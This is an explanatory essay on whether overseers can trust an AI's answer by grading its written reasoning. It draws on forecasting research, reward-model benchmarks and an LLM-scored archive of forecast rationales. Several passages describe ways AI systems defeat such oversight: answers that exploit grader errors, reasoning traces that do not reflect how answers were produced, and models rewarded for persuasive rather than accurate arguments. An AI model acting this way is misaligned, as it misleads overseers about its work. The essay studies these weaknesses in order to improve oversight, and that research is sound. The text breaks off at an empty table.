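# Can overseers judge an AI's correctness by grading the quality of its reasoning?

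## What it means to grade an AI's reasoning instead of its answer

People who use AI systems often have to act on an answer before anyone can check it. For example, a city council member who must vote on Friday on a cut to the police budget might ask an AI system how the cut would change the crime rate. The system returns an estimate and a page of argument for it. Next year's crime figures will come long after the vote, and they will show only what happened under the policy the council chose, so nobody will ever observe what the crime rate would have been under the other policy.

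The council member is an *overseer*, meaning the person, group or AI system responsible for judging an AI's work. The page of argument is a *rationale*, the written reasoning given to support an answer. *Rationale grading* means scoring that page for quality without knowing whether the estimate is correct. The council member has no *outcome feedback*, which is information about whether the answer turned out to be right. Such feedback might come from an answer key, a test, an experiment or later events.

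An overseer could ignore an AI's written reasoning and judge the system by its track record. That record is now very good on ordinary forecasting questions, which events eventually settle. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best specialised AI forecasters score 68.8 on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and machine forecasts. The typical superforecaster, a person with a record of unusual accuracy, scores 68.9. On this scale, giving every question a 50% chance scores 50, and being certain and right every time scores 100. The people and the machines answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment, but a head-to-head contest produced a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a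 difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

The council's question is different, though, because it asks what would happen *if* the council did something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may well have improved, and the institute is working on a better measurement. Until that is available, a good record on checkable questions is weak evidence about an uncheckable one, and the overseer still has to judge the answer by reading the AI's reasoning.

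Researchers treat this problem as part of *scalable oversight*, the search for methods of supervising AI on tasks its overseers cannot check directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two standard definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) described making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) described supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An overseer who lacks only time can choose which answers to check, but one who lacks the skill cannot check any. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen compares the overseer who lacks skill to a student who has to evaluate the teacher's solution. An *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, often reads the rationale instead of a person because it takes seconds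 where a person might take hours.

None of this is settled practice. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether the main proposals work on "fuzzy" research tasks, where it is hard to tell good work from bad.

### Three uses of a grade

How useful a grade is depends on what the overseer does with it. *Screening* means discarding work with low grades. *Picking the best* means collecting several answers to one question and acting on the one with the highest grade. *Training* means feeding the grades back into the model so that it produces more of whatever scored well. A grader that does one of these jobs well may not do the others well.

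A grader can be very good at screening out wrong answers and still usually pick a wrong one from a large batch. Suppose a grader gives full marks to every correct answer and catches 99% of the wrong ones, but also gives full marks to the 1% that are unusually persuasive. Suppose too that the question is so hard that the model gets it right only once in a thousand tries. In every thousand answers, about one correct answer and ten wrong ones will get full marks, so an overseer who picks one of the top-rated answers will be wrong roughly ten times in eleven. That is still better than choosing at random, but much worse than most people would expect from a grader that catches 99% of wrong answers.

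In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score forecasters' written explanations. The scores were better at flagging weak forecasts than at finding the very best ones. Graders can also be used to pick an answer from a batch of N model outputs, which is called *best-of-N sampling*. As N grows, the batch is more likely to contain a strong answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is also more likely to contain an answer that exploits an error in the grader.

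Picking and training also differ, and the evidence for this comes from correlations. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). It describes a tendency over many cases, so individual cases can go the other way even when the correlation is high.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for reward models, which are trained to give a piece of text a quality score. It mostly tests whether a reward model can pick out the one correct response among four. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models through it, then had each choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Benchmark scores correlated at .87 with performance on this second task. When they used 17 reward models to train a language model, benchmark scores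 predicted the results much less well. Reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models. Some of the top scorers helped little because they came from a different family of models than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

Those graders scored whole responses, not reasoning alone, so the numbers do not transfer directly to grading reasoning. But part of the explanation applies to graders in general. Picking an answer uses only the order of the grades, while training also depends on the gaps between them. A grader that ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score leaves the model little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate grader is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse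 in training than a less accurate one. Training also changes the responses the grader sees, because the model shifts toward whatever scores well.

### How good reasoning and right answers come apart

A rationale can deserve its high grade and still lead to a wrong answer through bad luck. How often this happens is easiest to see in forecasting. The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

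Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%. Forecaster A says 10% and forecaster B says 60%.

| | Score if the event happens (1 time in 10) | Score if it does not (9 times in 10) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| B says 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

For a true probability *p* and a forecast *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The term *p*(1 − *p*), 0.09 in this case, comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can have an expected score below it. B's error adds 0.25 to B's expected score. A is the better forecaster, but one time in ten the event happens and B gets the better score, 0.16 against A's 0.81. An overseer who judges by that single result will trust the wrong forecaster.

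Luck would matter much less over ten independent questions of the same kind, where B would come out ahead only about 1% of the time. But the council member has only one estimate and one vote, which is the main argument for grading reasoning. A's forecast was better when A made it, and a capable reader of both rationales might have seen that immediately, whereas it takes many rounds of outcomes to show it reliably. *Process accountability*, the practice of evaluating people on how they reach a judgment rather than how it turns out, rests on the same idea. Luck disappears entirely only in cases like mathematical proof, where valid reasoning guarantees the result.

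Faulty reasoning can also lead to a right answer. Two errors may cancel, or a model may recall the answer and then argue for it badly. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning traces from three small language models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning, and the problem was worst on knowledge-heavy questions. Those percentages depend on the paper's threshold for "flawed", and models this small are far less capable than today's best, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is in frontier models. Still, an overseer who screened such output by its reasoning alone would reject at least half of the right answers.

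A rationale may also have played no part in producing the answer. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests this in sixteen frontier models by deleting a step of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed in 74 to 88% of cases on five of six tasks, but in only 24% on medical questions. Most general-purpose models usually gave the same answer with the step missing, which suggests that they had not relied on that step. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a more direct sign of unfaithfulness, which is that researchers can decode a model's final answer from its internal activity before it has written any reasoning.

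The text shown to a user may be even further from the reasoning that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compares the reasoning that models wrote before giving a moral verdict with the justification they then gave users. The two did not always use the same arguments, and the justification was weaker. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect written reasoning to become a poorer guide to how models reach their answers as models grow more capable, partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

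How much an unfaithful rationale matters depends on the kind of support it gives. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer. The council member's page, however, is valuable largely as evidence that the estimate came from careful work. If the estimate came from somewhere else, a high grade reflects only the quality of the page as a piece of writing.

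Graders often can't tell whether reasoning is good, though the discussion so far has assumed they can. *RAudit* (2026) describes a method of auditing a model's reasoning without the answer key, by looking for places where the derivation and the conclusion disagree. The method failed on 51 questions about cause and effect, where the models named their variables, argued coherently and reached the same biased conclusion under every intervention the researchers tried. The bias ran through the whole derivation, so a consistency check could not detect it. A grader can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most oversight experiments record whether a judge rejects a flawed solution, and far fewer record whether the judge found the real flaw. A judge who objects to the wrong step still gets credit in most experiments,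 but may well miss the next error.

Disagreement between graders is one warning sign, and researchers often report it using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Raters who put most items in the same category will often match by chance, so kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is fairly high. When Karvetski and colleagues divided human ratings of rationales into high and low, pairs of raters matched 68.6% of the time, but the average kappa was only .12.

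High agreement would not be enough either, because graders can all favor the wrong qualities. The case against grading reasoning is that the grader may reward what sounds good. Karvetski and colleagues observe that readers can often tell when an explanation is detailed or persuasive, but that such explanations aren't necessarily accurate. Language models have shown the same weakness as graders. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words. Both models are long out of date, so the result is no guide to current judges.

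Recchia and colleagues describe a case in which a better judge might not help. In their example, a model is asked which word is most likely to come next in an unfinished document. Its best guess may rest on many statistical cues that it cannot put into words, while a less likely word may be easier to defend. If training rewards the more convincing argument, the model has an incentive to give the less likely word. A grader can then assess both rationales correctly and still mark down the more accurate answer, because its rationale is worse.

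The modern study of forecasting grew out of a similar distrust of explanations. Harford recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford writes that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification". Tetlock got past this by collecting predictions that events could prove wrong and waiting to see what happened. The specialists did barely better than random guessing.

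## A forecasting tournament that scored people on method or on accuracy

Three decades after Tetlock began collecting predictions, he and other psychologists ran an experiment that compared judging forecasters on their method with judging them on their accuracy. They told one group that only the quality of their method would count (*process accountability*), a second that only their accuracy would count (*outcome accountability*), and a third that both would count equally (*hybrid accountability*). If scoring people on their reasoning made them as accurate as scoring them on their results, an overseer who never learns the results would lose little by grading reasoning instead.

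### The laboratory case for judging method

Earlier experiments gave good reason to expect process accountability to work better than outcome accountability. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review leaned toward that view, and *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the studies behind it. Typically, experimenters told some participants that they would have to explain how they reached their judgments, and told others that someone would check the judgments themselves. Participants who expected to explain themselves weighed the evidence more thoroughly and were less likely to keep investing in a failing project. In a 1996 study by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, such participants also gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. One proposed explanation is that being judged on results adds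 stress without offering any guidance, while having to give reasons makes people think about how to decide well.

Process accountability did not improve overall accuracy in the 1996 study, as Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. It improved calibration in one experiment and, in the other, people's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Sluga (2021), in *Hour of Judgment*, looked for the calibration benefit in a different task and did not find it.

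A more basic limit is that the benefit of process accountability seems to depend on the kind of question. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in *elemental* tasks, where each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the answer, but not in *configural* tasks, where the effect of one piece of evidence depends on the others.

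Hoffmann and colleagues' own experiments show the difference. Participants estimated how poisonous a bug was from four visible features, such as the length of its legs, each scored from 0 to 5. In the elemental version, toxicity was 4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ + *x*₄, so one more point on the first feature always added 4. In the configural version, the formula was

(4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ + *x*₄ + 2*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃*x*₄) / 8.5.

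Here, one more point on the first feature added about 0.5 when the second and third features were both 0, and about 6.4 when they were both 5.

People can solve the elemental version by working out how much each feature matters and adding up the effects. They can put this method into words and improve it by thinking harder. In configural tasks, people tend to do well by remembering similar cases, and de Langhe and colleagues argue that having to explain yourself doesn't improve that kind of memory. The council member's question is probably closer to configural, since the effect of a police budget cut may well depend on which units lose staff and what else is happening in the city.

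Even the advantage in elemental tasks may be small. Sluga repeated de Langhe and colleagues' elemental experiment, in which participants predict the popularity of phones for elderly people from features such as color and size. Participants held accountable for their process again made smaller errors, but the effect was about half the original size and its margin of error included zero. Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit from requiring people to justify their judgments in either kind of task.

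They also scored how much information each participant's justifications contained, which is close to grading rationales. These scores were almost no help in identifying who judged well, correlating with accuracy at −.03 in the configural task and .16 in the elemental one. But only about 50 people wrote justifications in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest relationship.

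*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pools nine experiments and finds no overall difference between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability led to better performance on simpler tasks and outcome accountability on more complex ones, which fits de Langhe and colleagues' result. But the findings varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity, and 422 of the 1,080 participants came from the forecasting tournament, so the analysis is not independent support for the tournament's findings.

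Patil and colleagues raise a different doubt about the laboratory work. Experimenters usually kept the standard for good reasoning vague on purpose. Participants who don't know what the evaluator wants have to prepare for any objection, which makes them think more broadly. Real organizations tend to have definite standards, and employees can satisfy these by conforming, even when the standards are poor. An AI developer who grades rationales against a fixed rubric is in much the same position.

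### How the tournament scored reasoning

The choice between the two systems mattered to American intelligence agencies, whose official standards mostly concerned process, such as how analysts described their sources and expressed uncertainty. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out arguments against each system. Judging analysts on outcomes can punish bad luck, and it gives managers a reason to inflate accuracy scores by adding easy questions or reclassifying errors as "almost right". Good practice can turn into ritual when analysts are judged on process, because they may put their effort into looking rigorous instead of understanding the world.

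Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested both systems in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. From August 2014 to June 2015, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities and written reasons, and could update their forecasts until each question was settled.

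Everyone began with a 90-minute online course in a set of guidelines called CHAMPS KNOW. The CHAMPS half is about reasoning with probabilities:

- **C**omparison classes: find out how often similar events have happened before.
- **H**unt for information.
- **A**djust the forecast as news arrives and time passes.
- **M**athematical and statistical models: use them where they exist.
- **P**ost-mortems: go back over past forecasts, both good and bad.
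- **S**elect effort: work hardest on the questions where it will pay off.

The KNOW half is about politics. Its four guidelines are to **k**now the power players and what constrains them, learn the **n**orms and procedures of institutions, consider **o**ther perspectives such as popular movements, and allow for **w**ildcards.

Process forecasters learned that their score would depend on how well they followed guidelines for good practice and that bad luck could not lower it. Outcome forecasters got the same guidelines but were free to ignore them, because only accuracy counted toward their score.

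The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it was based on behavior. For people working alone, Chang and colleagues counted forecasts per question, links in written reasons, news stories clicked on, and "key comments", which were rationales the forecaster had marked as especially useful. The researchers chose these four measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the three previous seasons. Forecasters knew roughly how this half of the score worked but not which behaviors it counted.

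The other half came from readers. Trained forecasters from a separate part of the tournament rated the key comments from 1 to 5, without seeing the probability the writer had given. They judged how useful a comment was for their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied the guidelines. An average of 10.8 people rated each comment, and the researchers corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient. Only this half is rationale grading in the strict sense, because the raters scored the reasoning before anyone knew the answer. The experiment therefore tests rationale grading only in combination with behavioral measures.

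### Higher-rated reasoning, less accurate forecasts

Chang and colleagues compared the groups by averaging the forecasts within each one and scoring the average every day. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it is double the 0-to-1 score, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

| What counted | Brier score of the pooled forecast (0 to 2, lower is better) | Views of a rationale after which the reader changed their forecast |
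|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group was more accurate, by a modest margin that was too large to attribute to chance. For scale, a forecaster who gave the correct answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 59% would score about 0.33, and one who gave it 63% would score about 0.28. The process group still did much better than a coin flip.

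The gap also widened as each question approached its closing date, and it was somewhat larger for questions late in the season than for early ones. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign of learning. Guidelines sum up what worked in the past, while people judged only on their results can drop a method that has stopped working and try something else.

The gap between process forecasters and those scored on accuracy was much smaller for individuals than for pooled forecasts. Chang and colleagues estimate that process forecasters' Brier scores were worse by 0.018 individually and by 0.053 when pooled. Measured by the distance between forecast and outcome, the overall difference at the individual level was not statistically significant. Averaging cancels out errors that people do not share, so the pooled gap may be larger because process forecasters, all aiming at the same standard, made more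 of the same mistakes. This is a conjecture, because the two analyses also handled the forecasts differently.

In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines were more accurate than those who did not. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to follow the guidelines, was the least accurate. Good practice can be a sign of a good forecaster without being the whole cause of good forecasts. Someone who looks up comparison classes out of curiosity may also be careful in ways that no score measures, and rewarding everyone for looking them up does not give them those other habits.

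Readers rated the process group's rationales as more useful and, as the table shows, changed their own forecasts more often after seeing them. About 85% of all such changes were improvements, so a more persuasive rationale usually helped its readers. Some of those improvements may have come from other news, since forecasts tend to get better as a deadline nears. If the 85% rate held in every group, 1,000 views of process-scored rationales would produce about 90 helpful changes and 16 harmful ones, compared with about 70 helpful and 12 harmful for outcome-scored rationales.

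But the average gain in accuracy per change was about the same whichever group had written the rationale. The process forecasters had become better at getting readers to act without giving better advice. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may often misjudge how much they learn from each other's explanations. An overseer who trusted the process group more because its rationales were more convincing would have picked the group with the worst forecasts.

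### Was it a fair test of process accountability?

The guidelines may have been too poor for following them closely to help much. Chang and colleagues reply that training in CHAMPS KNOW had improved accuracy in earlier experiments, and that the behavior measured by the process score had been associated with accuracy for three years. However, the pooled forecast of an outcome group that received no training scored 0.269, statistically indistinguishable from the trained outcome group's 0.277. If the training didn't detectably improve the pooled forecast that season, rewarding people for applying it may not have helped much either. The tournament is therefore stronger evidence against this process score than against all process scores.

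The two groups also received different feedback. Outcome forecasters got a new accuracy score whenever one of their questions was settled, about three times a month, while process scores came monthly. For the first three months, feedback on written reasons consisted of examples of good rationales, and forecasters saw ratings of their own only later. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that more detailed comments might have helped the process group. Dropout may also have biased the comparison, in either direction. Among people working alone, 22% of process forecasters left before the end, compared with 14% of outcome forecasters.

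In other respects, the process group had it easier than an overseer of AI would. Its members learned the outcomes of their questions, although they didn't get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. They could learn from their mistakes even though those mistakes didn't affect their scores. The researchers had also used three seasons of results to decide which behavior to reward. A council member grading an AI's page about police budgets has no such record of which arguments lead to correct estimates. Without any outcomes to learn from, the process group would probably have done worse.

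It is much less clear whether process accountability is better than no accountability. A group with no accountability scored 0.411, far worse than the process group, but Chang and colleagues did not assign people to that group at random. They recruited them through press coverage, applied fewer entry requirements, gave them no training and put them on a separate platform. The same problem affects their estimate that outcome accountability was about twice as effective as process accountability, because the estimate uses the no-accountability group as its baseline. It does not affect the direct comparison between process and outcome accountability, because people were randomly assigned to those two groups.

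### From forecasters to trained models

The tournament resembles training more than the other two uses of a grade, screening and picking the best. People received scores for ten months and changed what they did in response. Nobody used the ratings to throw out weak forecasts or choose between competing ones, so the results provide little evidence about those two uses.

The lesson most likely to carry over to AI is that a sign of good work can become less reliable once it is scored. Forecasters who add many links when links earn no points are probably doing more research, but once links earn points, a forecaster can add them without doing the research. A model trained on the same measure could learn the same shortcut, because training strengthens whatever raises the model's score. The effect might well be stronger in a model, because the forecasters did not know the exact formula and many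 of them presumably wanted to be right anyway, whereas training favors accuracy only if the score rewards it.

Other parts of the explanation are specific to people. Chang and colleagues had predicted that process accountability would make forecasters self-conscious and give them an excuse to play it safe, since anyone who followed the rules could claim to have done their best. Patil and colleagues add that people respond to whether an evaluator seems to respect them. Neither mechanism has an obvious counterpart in how training adjusts a model, so we can't infer the size of the gap for an AI from its size in the tournament.

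The readers were also unusual in that they had taken the same course as the writers and were forecasting themselves, and averaging about eleven ratings smooths out much of the disagreement between individuals. An overseer reading the work of a more capable system may have neither advantage. The finding that 85% of changed forecasts improved also depends on the writers, who had good reason to share what they knew and little to gain from misleading anyone. A model that has learned to defend whatever answer it gives could be just as persuasive but help its readers much less.

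The hybrid accountability result is the most encouraging one for an overseer who can check some answers but not others. When forecasts were pooled, the hybrid group closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between the process and outcome groups, and its individual members were about as accurate as the outcome forecasters. It also kept most of the process group's advantage in persuading readers. Chang and colleagues tried only an even split between the two scores, so a different mix might do better. But every hybrid forecaster received accuracy scores on the same kind of question they were answering, so the experiment does not show whether accuracy scores on checkable questions would improve answers to uncheckable ones.

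Comparing the groups also doesn't show whether better reasoning goes with better forecasts within a group. The process group could write the best-rated rationales and make the worst forecasts even if its highest-rated members were also its most accurate. Finding out requires matching individual rationales with how the forecasts turned out, as researchers later did with the tournament's archive.

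## Scoring 55,000 written forecasts for reasoning quality

The accountability experiment took place in the final season of a larger forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015 and produced 424,764 written rationales. The outcome of every question they addressed is now known, so researchers can check whether better-argued forecasts were also more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues did this for 55,463 of the rationales, using a language model to read them.

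Earlier researchers had searched such text with cruder tools. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the writing of the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters in its data, and found that the accurate ones wrote more and used more complex language. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) looked for a specific habit of mind, the use of comparison classes, which is the first of the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines. In one example, forecasters were asked in 2019 whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another used a comparison class, pointing out that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

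They trained a program to detect such comparison classes from words like "average" and "past". Forecasters who used comparison classes more often were more accurate, with a correlation of .18 among paid online workers and .32 in the 2011–2015 tournament. In the tournament's final season, the program's scores also correlated more strongly with accuracy than the forecasters' own reports of whether they had used a comparison class (.33 against .15). But the program could detect only this one habit, and only from vocabulary, whereas a language model can look for many habits at once and judge them by meaning.

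### From a written forecast to a single number

Karvetski and colleagues kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. The length limit removed a lot of boilerplate, such as the phrase "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times in the archive. The remaining rationales covered 368 questions and were still short, with a median of 35 words.

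Drawing on research into judgment and forecasting, the researchers then wrote plain-language descriptions of sixty reasoning patterns, which they call *Explanation Quality Markers* (EQMs). They predicted in advance whether each marker would go with more accurate forecasts, less accurate forecasts or neither. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, used the descriptions to score each rationale on every marker as 0 (absent), 1 (partial or mixed) or 2 (clearly present). Scoring the whole set cost about $400.

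GPT-4o also saw the forecaster's probability, though not the outcome, so the EQM score grades the rationale and the answer together. Eleven days before the deadline, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that international talks with North Korea would resume, writing that time was running out and that Kim had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. That argument fits a forecast of 2%. The same rationale with a forecast of 60% would have deserved a high score on a marker for forecasts that do not match their reasoning.

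To turn the marker scores into one number, the researchers used a form of regression called LASSO. An ordinary regression gives each marker a weight, choosing the weights so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the forecast's actual accuracy. With dozens of overlapping markers, some of those weights will reflect coincidences in the data. LASSO reduces this problem by adding a penalty for weight. It minimizes

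Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w*₀ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|,

where *y*ᵢ is the accuracy of forecast *i*, *x*ᵢⱼ is its score on marker *j*, *w*ⱼ is that marker's weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A marker that does not reduce the error enough to justify the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero. The researchers split the questions into five groups and scored each group with weights fitted on the other four, so no forecast's own outcome influenced its score. Fitting the weights at all requires questions with known outcomes, which the council member does not have.

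The researchers measured each forecast's accuracy as the crowd's Brier score minus the forecast's own, where the crowd's forecast was the median of the previous eleven forecasts on the question. If the crowd says 20%, the forecaster says 10% and the event does not happen, the crowd scores 0.04 and the forecaster 0.01, for a relative accuracy of +0.03. The average forecast scored −0.04, slightly worse than the crowd. For people who had written at least ten usable rationales, the researchers also calculated each person's accuracy over a season, in standard deviations from the average forecaster on the same questions.

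The researchers dropped ten markers that each appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Of the other 50, LASSO kept 19 for predicting the accuracy of individual forecasts and 20 for predicting the accuracy of forecasters. The table shows some of the largest weights. The two columns use different units, so the weights are comparable only within a column.

| Marker | What GPT-4o looked for | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
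|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The probability fits the argument | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | The outcome is inevitable or cannot happen | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Timing | The forecast takes account of the time left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Teaming Agree | The writer agrees with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Extreme Confidence | The event "will" or "will not" happen | −0.019 | 0 |
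| Confirmation Bias | Evidence for only the favored outcome | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification Bias | A complex situation made too simple | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Inside View | No use of past events or precedents | 0 | −0.027 |

Among individual markers that clearly correlated with accuracy, the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the correlation for 21 of 23 when looking at single forecasts and 34 of 36 when looking at forecasters. In one exception, people who complained that a situation was too complex to predict tended to be slightly more accurate.

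The weights are harder to interpret than those correlations. Extreme Confidence and Inevitable or Impossible have very similar descriptions, yet their weights for single forecasts have opposite signs. Each weight reflects what a marker adds once the others are in the formula, so the table isn't a list of habits to adopt or avoid. Teaming Agree may not measure reasoning at all, and part of its weight may come from identifying who was on a good team. Only people in teams could agree with a teammate, and teams were more accurate than people working alone, partly because the organizers put the best performers from earlier seasons together.

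### How closely the score tracks accuracy

The EQM score correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at .51 with the accuracy of forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues ran the same procedure on 122 features from older text analysis, including the comparison-class program, and got .06 for single forecasts and .39 for forecasters. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the EQM score accounts for under 4% of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts and about 26% between forecasters.

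Averaging explains much of the difference between .19 and .51. Suppose luck causes nine times as much variance in single results as skill does. Even a perfect measure of skill would then correlate with single results at only √(1/10), or .32. Averaging each person's results over 30 questions would cut the variance from luck to a thirtieth, and the same measure would correlate with those averages at √(1/1.3), or .88. Averaging also reduces errors in the EQM scores, since one 35-word note may be a poor sample of how someone usually thinks. Some of the difference may also arise because the seasonal measure, unlike the single-forecast measure, gives credit for updating a forecast as news arrives.

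The low correlation for single forecasts is therefore weaker evidence against grading reasoning than it seems, but it is the correlation that applies to the council member, who has one estimate. If the results carried over to AI, reading many rationales from two systems might show which system is better. It would help much less in deciding which of a system's answers to trust.

A forecaster's track record is still a better guide to skill than the EQM score. When Karvetski and colleagues compared adjacent seasons, accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with accuracy in the next, compared with .55 for the EQM score. The .55 also partly reflects how many questions each person had answered, because the formula in this test included that number and the accuracy measure pulled people who had answered few questions toward the average.

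For single forecasts the order was reversed, with correlations of .16 for the EQM score and .13 for the writer's past accuracy. The rationale contains information about the question at hand that a track record, which is the same for every forecast a person makes, does not. This is some reason to grade reasoning even when a track record exists, although both correlations are small.

Hindsight could have inflated all these figures. GPT-4o was trained on text written up to October 2023, which may have included the outcomes of events between 2011 and 2015, so it could have marked down arguments simply because they led to the wrong answer. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the weights from the old tournament, unchanged, to 42,809 rationales from a separate experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. The correlations were only a little lower than before, at .16 for single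 forecasts and .46 for forecasters, and hindsight can't explain them. The new forecasters also gave ranges of values instead of probabilities, so the score does not depend on one format. However, the experiment had only 24 questions.

The choice of grader made little difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced correlations of .15 and .54 on the original data. The way the grader was prompted could matter much more. When GPT-4o scored the sixty markers one at a time instead of all together, only about 60% of its scores stayed the same. Scoring them separately, it reported a clear mismatch between forecast and argument in 497 of 500 rationales, although it had rated the two as consistent in nearly every case when it scored all the markers together.

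### Weak forecasts stand out, excellent ones do not

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts by EQM score into nine equal groups and calculated the average accuracy of each. They did the same for forecasters. The table shows, for each third of the scores, how much accuracy rose from the lowest group to the highest.

| | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, 2011–2015 (Brier points relative to the crowd) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
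| Forecasters, 2011–2015 (standard deviations) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Single forecasts, 2025 (rank from 0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forecasters, 2025 (average rank from 0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In the original data, individual forecasts in the lowest group trailed the crowd by 0.13 on average, and those in the third-lowest group trailed it by 0.04. Above that point, a higher score made very little difference, so an overseer could use a low score as a reason to doubt a forecast but would gain almost nothing by preferring a very high score to a middling one.

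Even as a screen, the score does less for the average than one might hope. Suppose an overseer discards the lowest ninth, about 6,200 forecasts. The remaining eight-ninths have an average of

(−0.04 − ⅑ × (−0.13)) ÷ ⁸⁄₉ ≈ −0.03.

Discarding the ninth of forecasts with the lowest reasoning scores improves the average Brier score by only about 0.01, and the remaining forecasts are still slightly worse than the crowd. The discarded forecasts were much worse than the others, but there were too few of them to change the average much. A low reasoning score is more useful as a warning about a single forecast. A forecast in the lowest ninth has an expected Brier score about 0.10 worse than the rest, which is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer a probability of 60% and 75%.

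The same asymmetry limits how much the score can improve pooled forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the ten or twenty with the best scores, and compared the pooled result with that of all thirty. Selecting by single-forecast scores barely helped, especially when they pooled by taking the median. The median already limits the effect of extreme forecasts, much as screening them out would. Suppose five people forecast 5%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 80% for an event that does not happen. The median is 12%, and removing the 80% forecast lowers it only to 11%.

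| | Mean | Brier score of the mean | Median | Brier score of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
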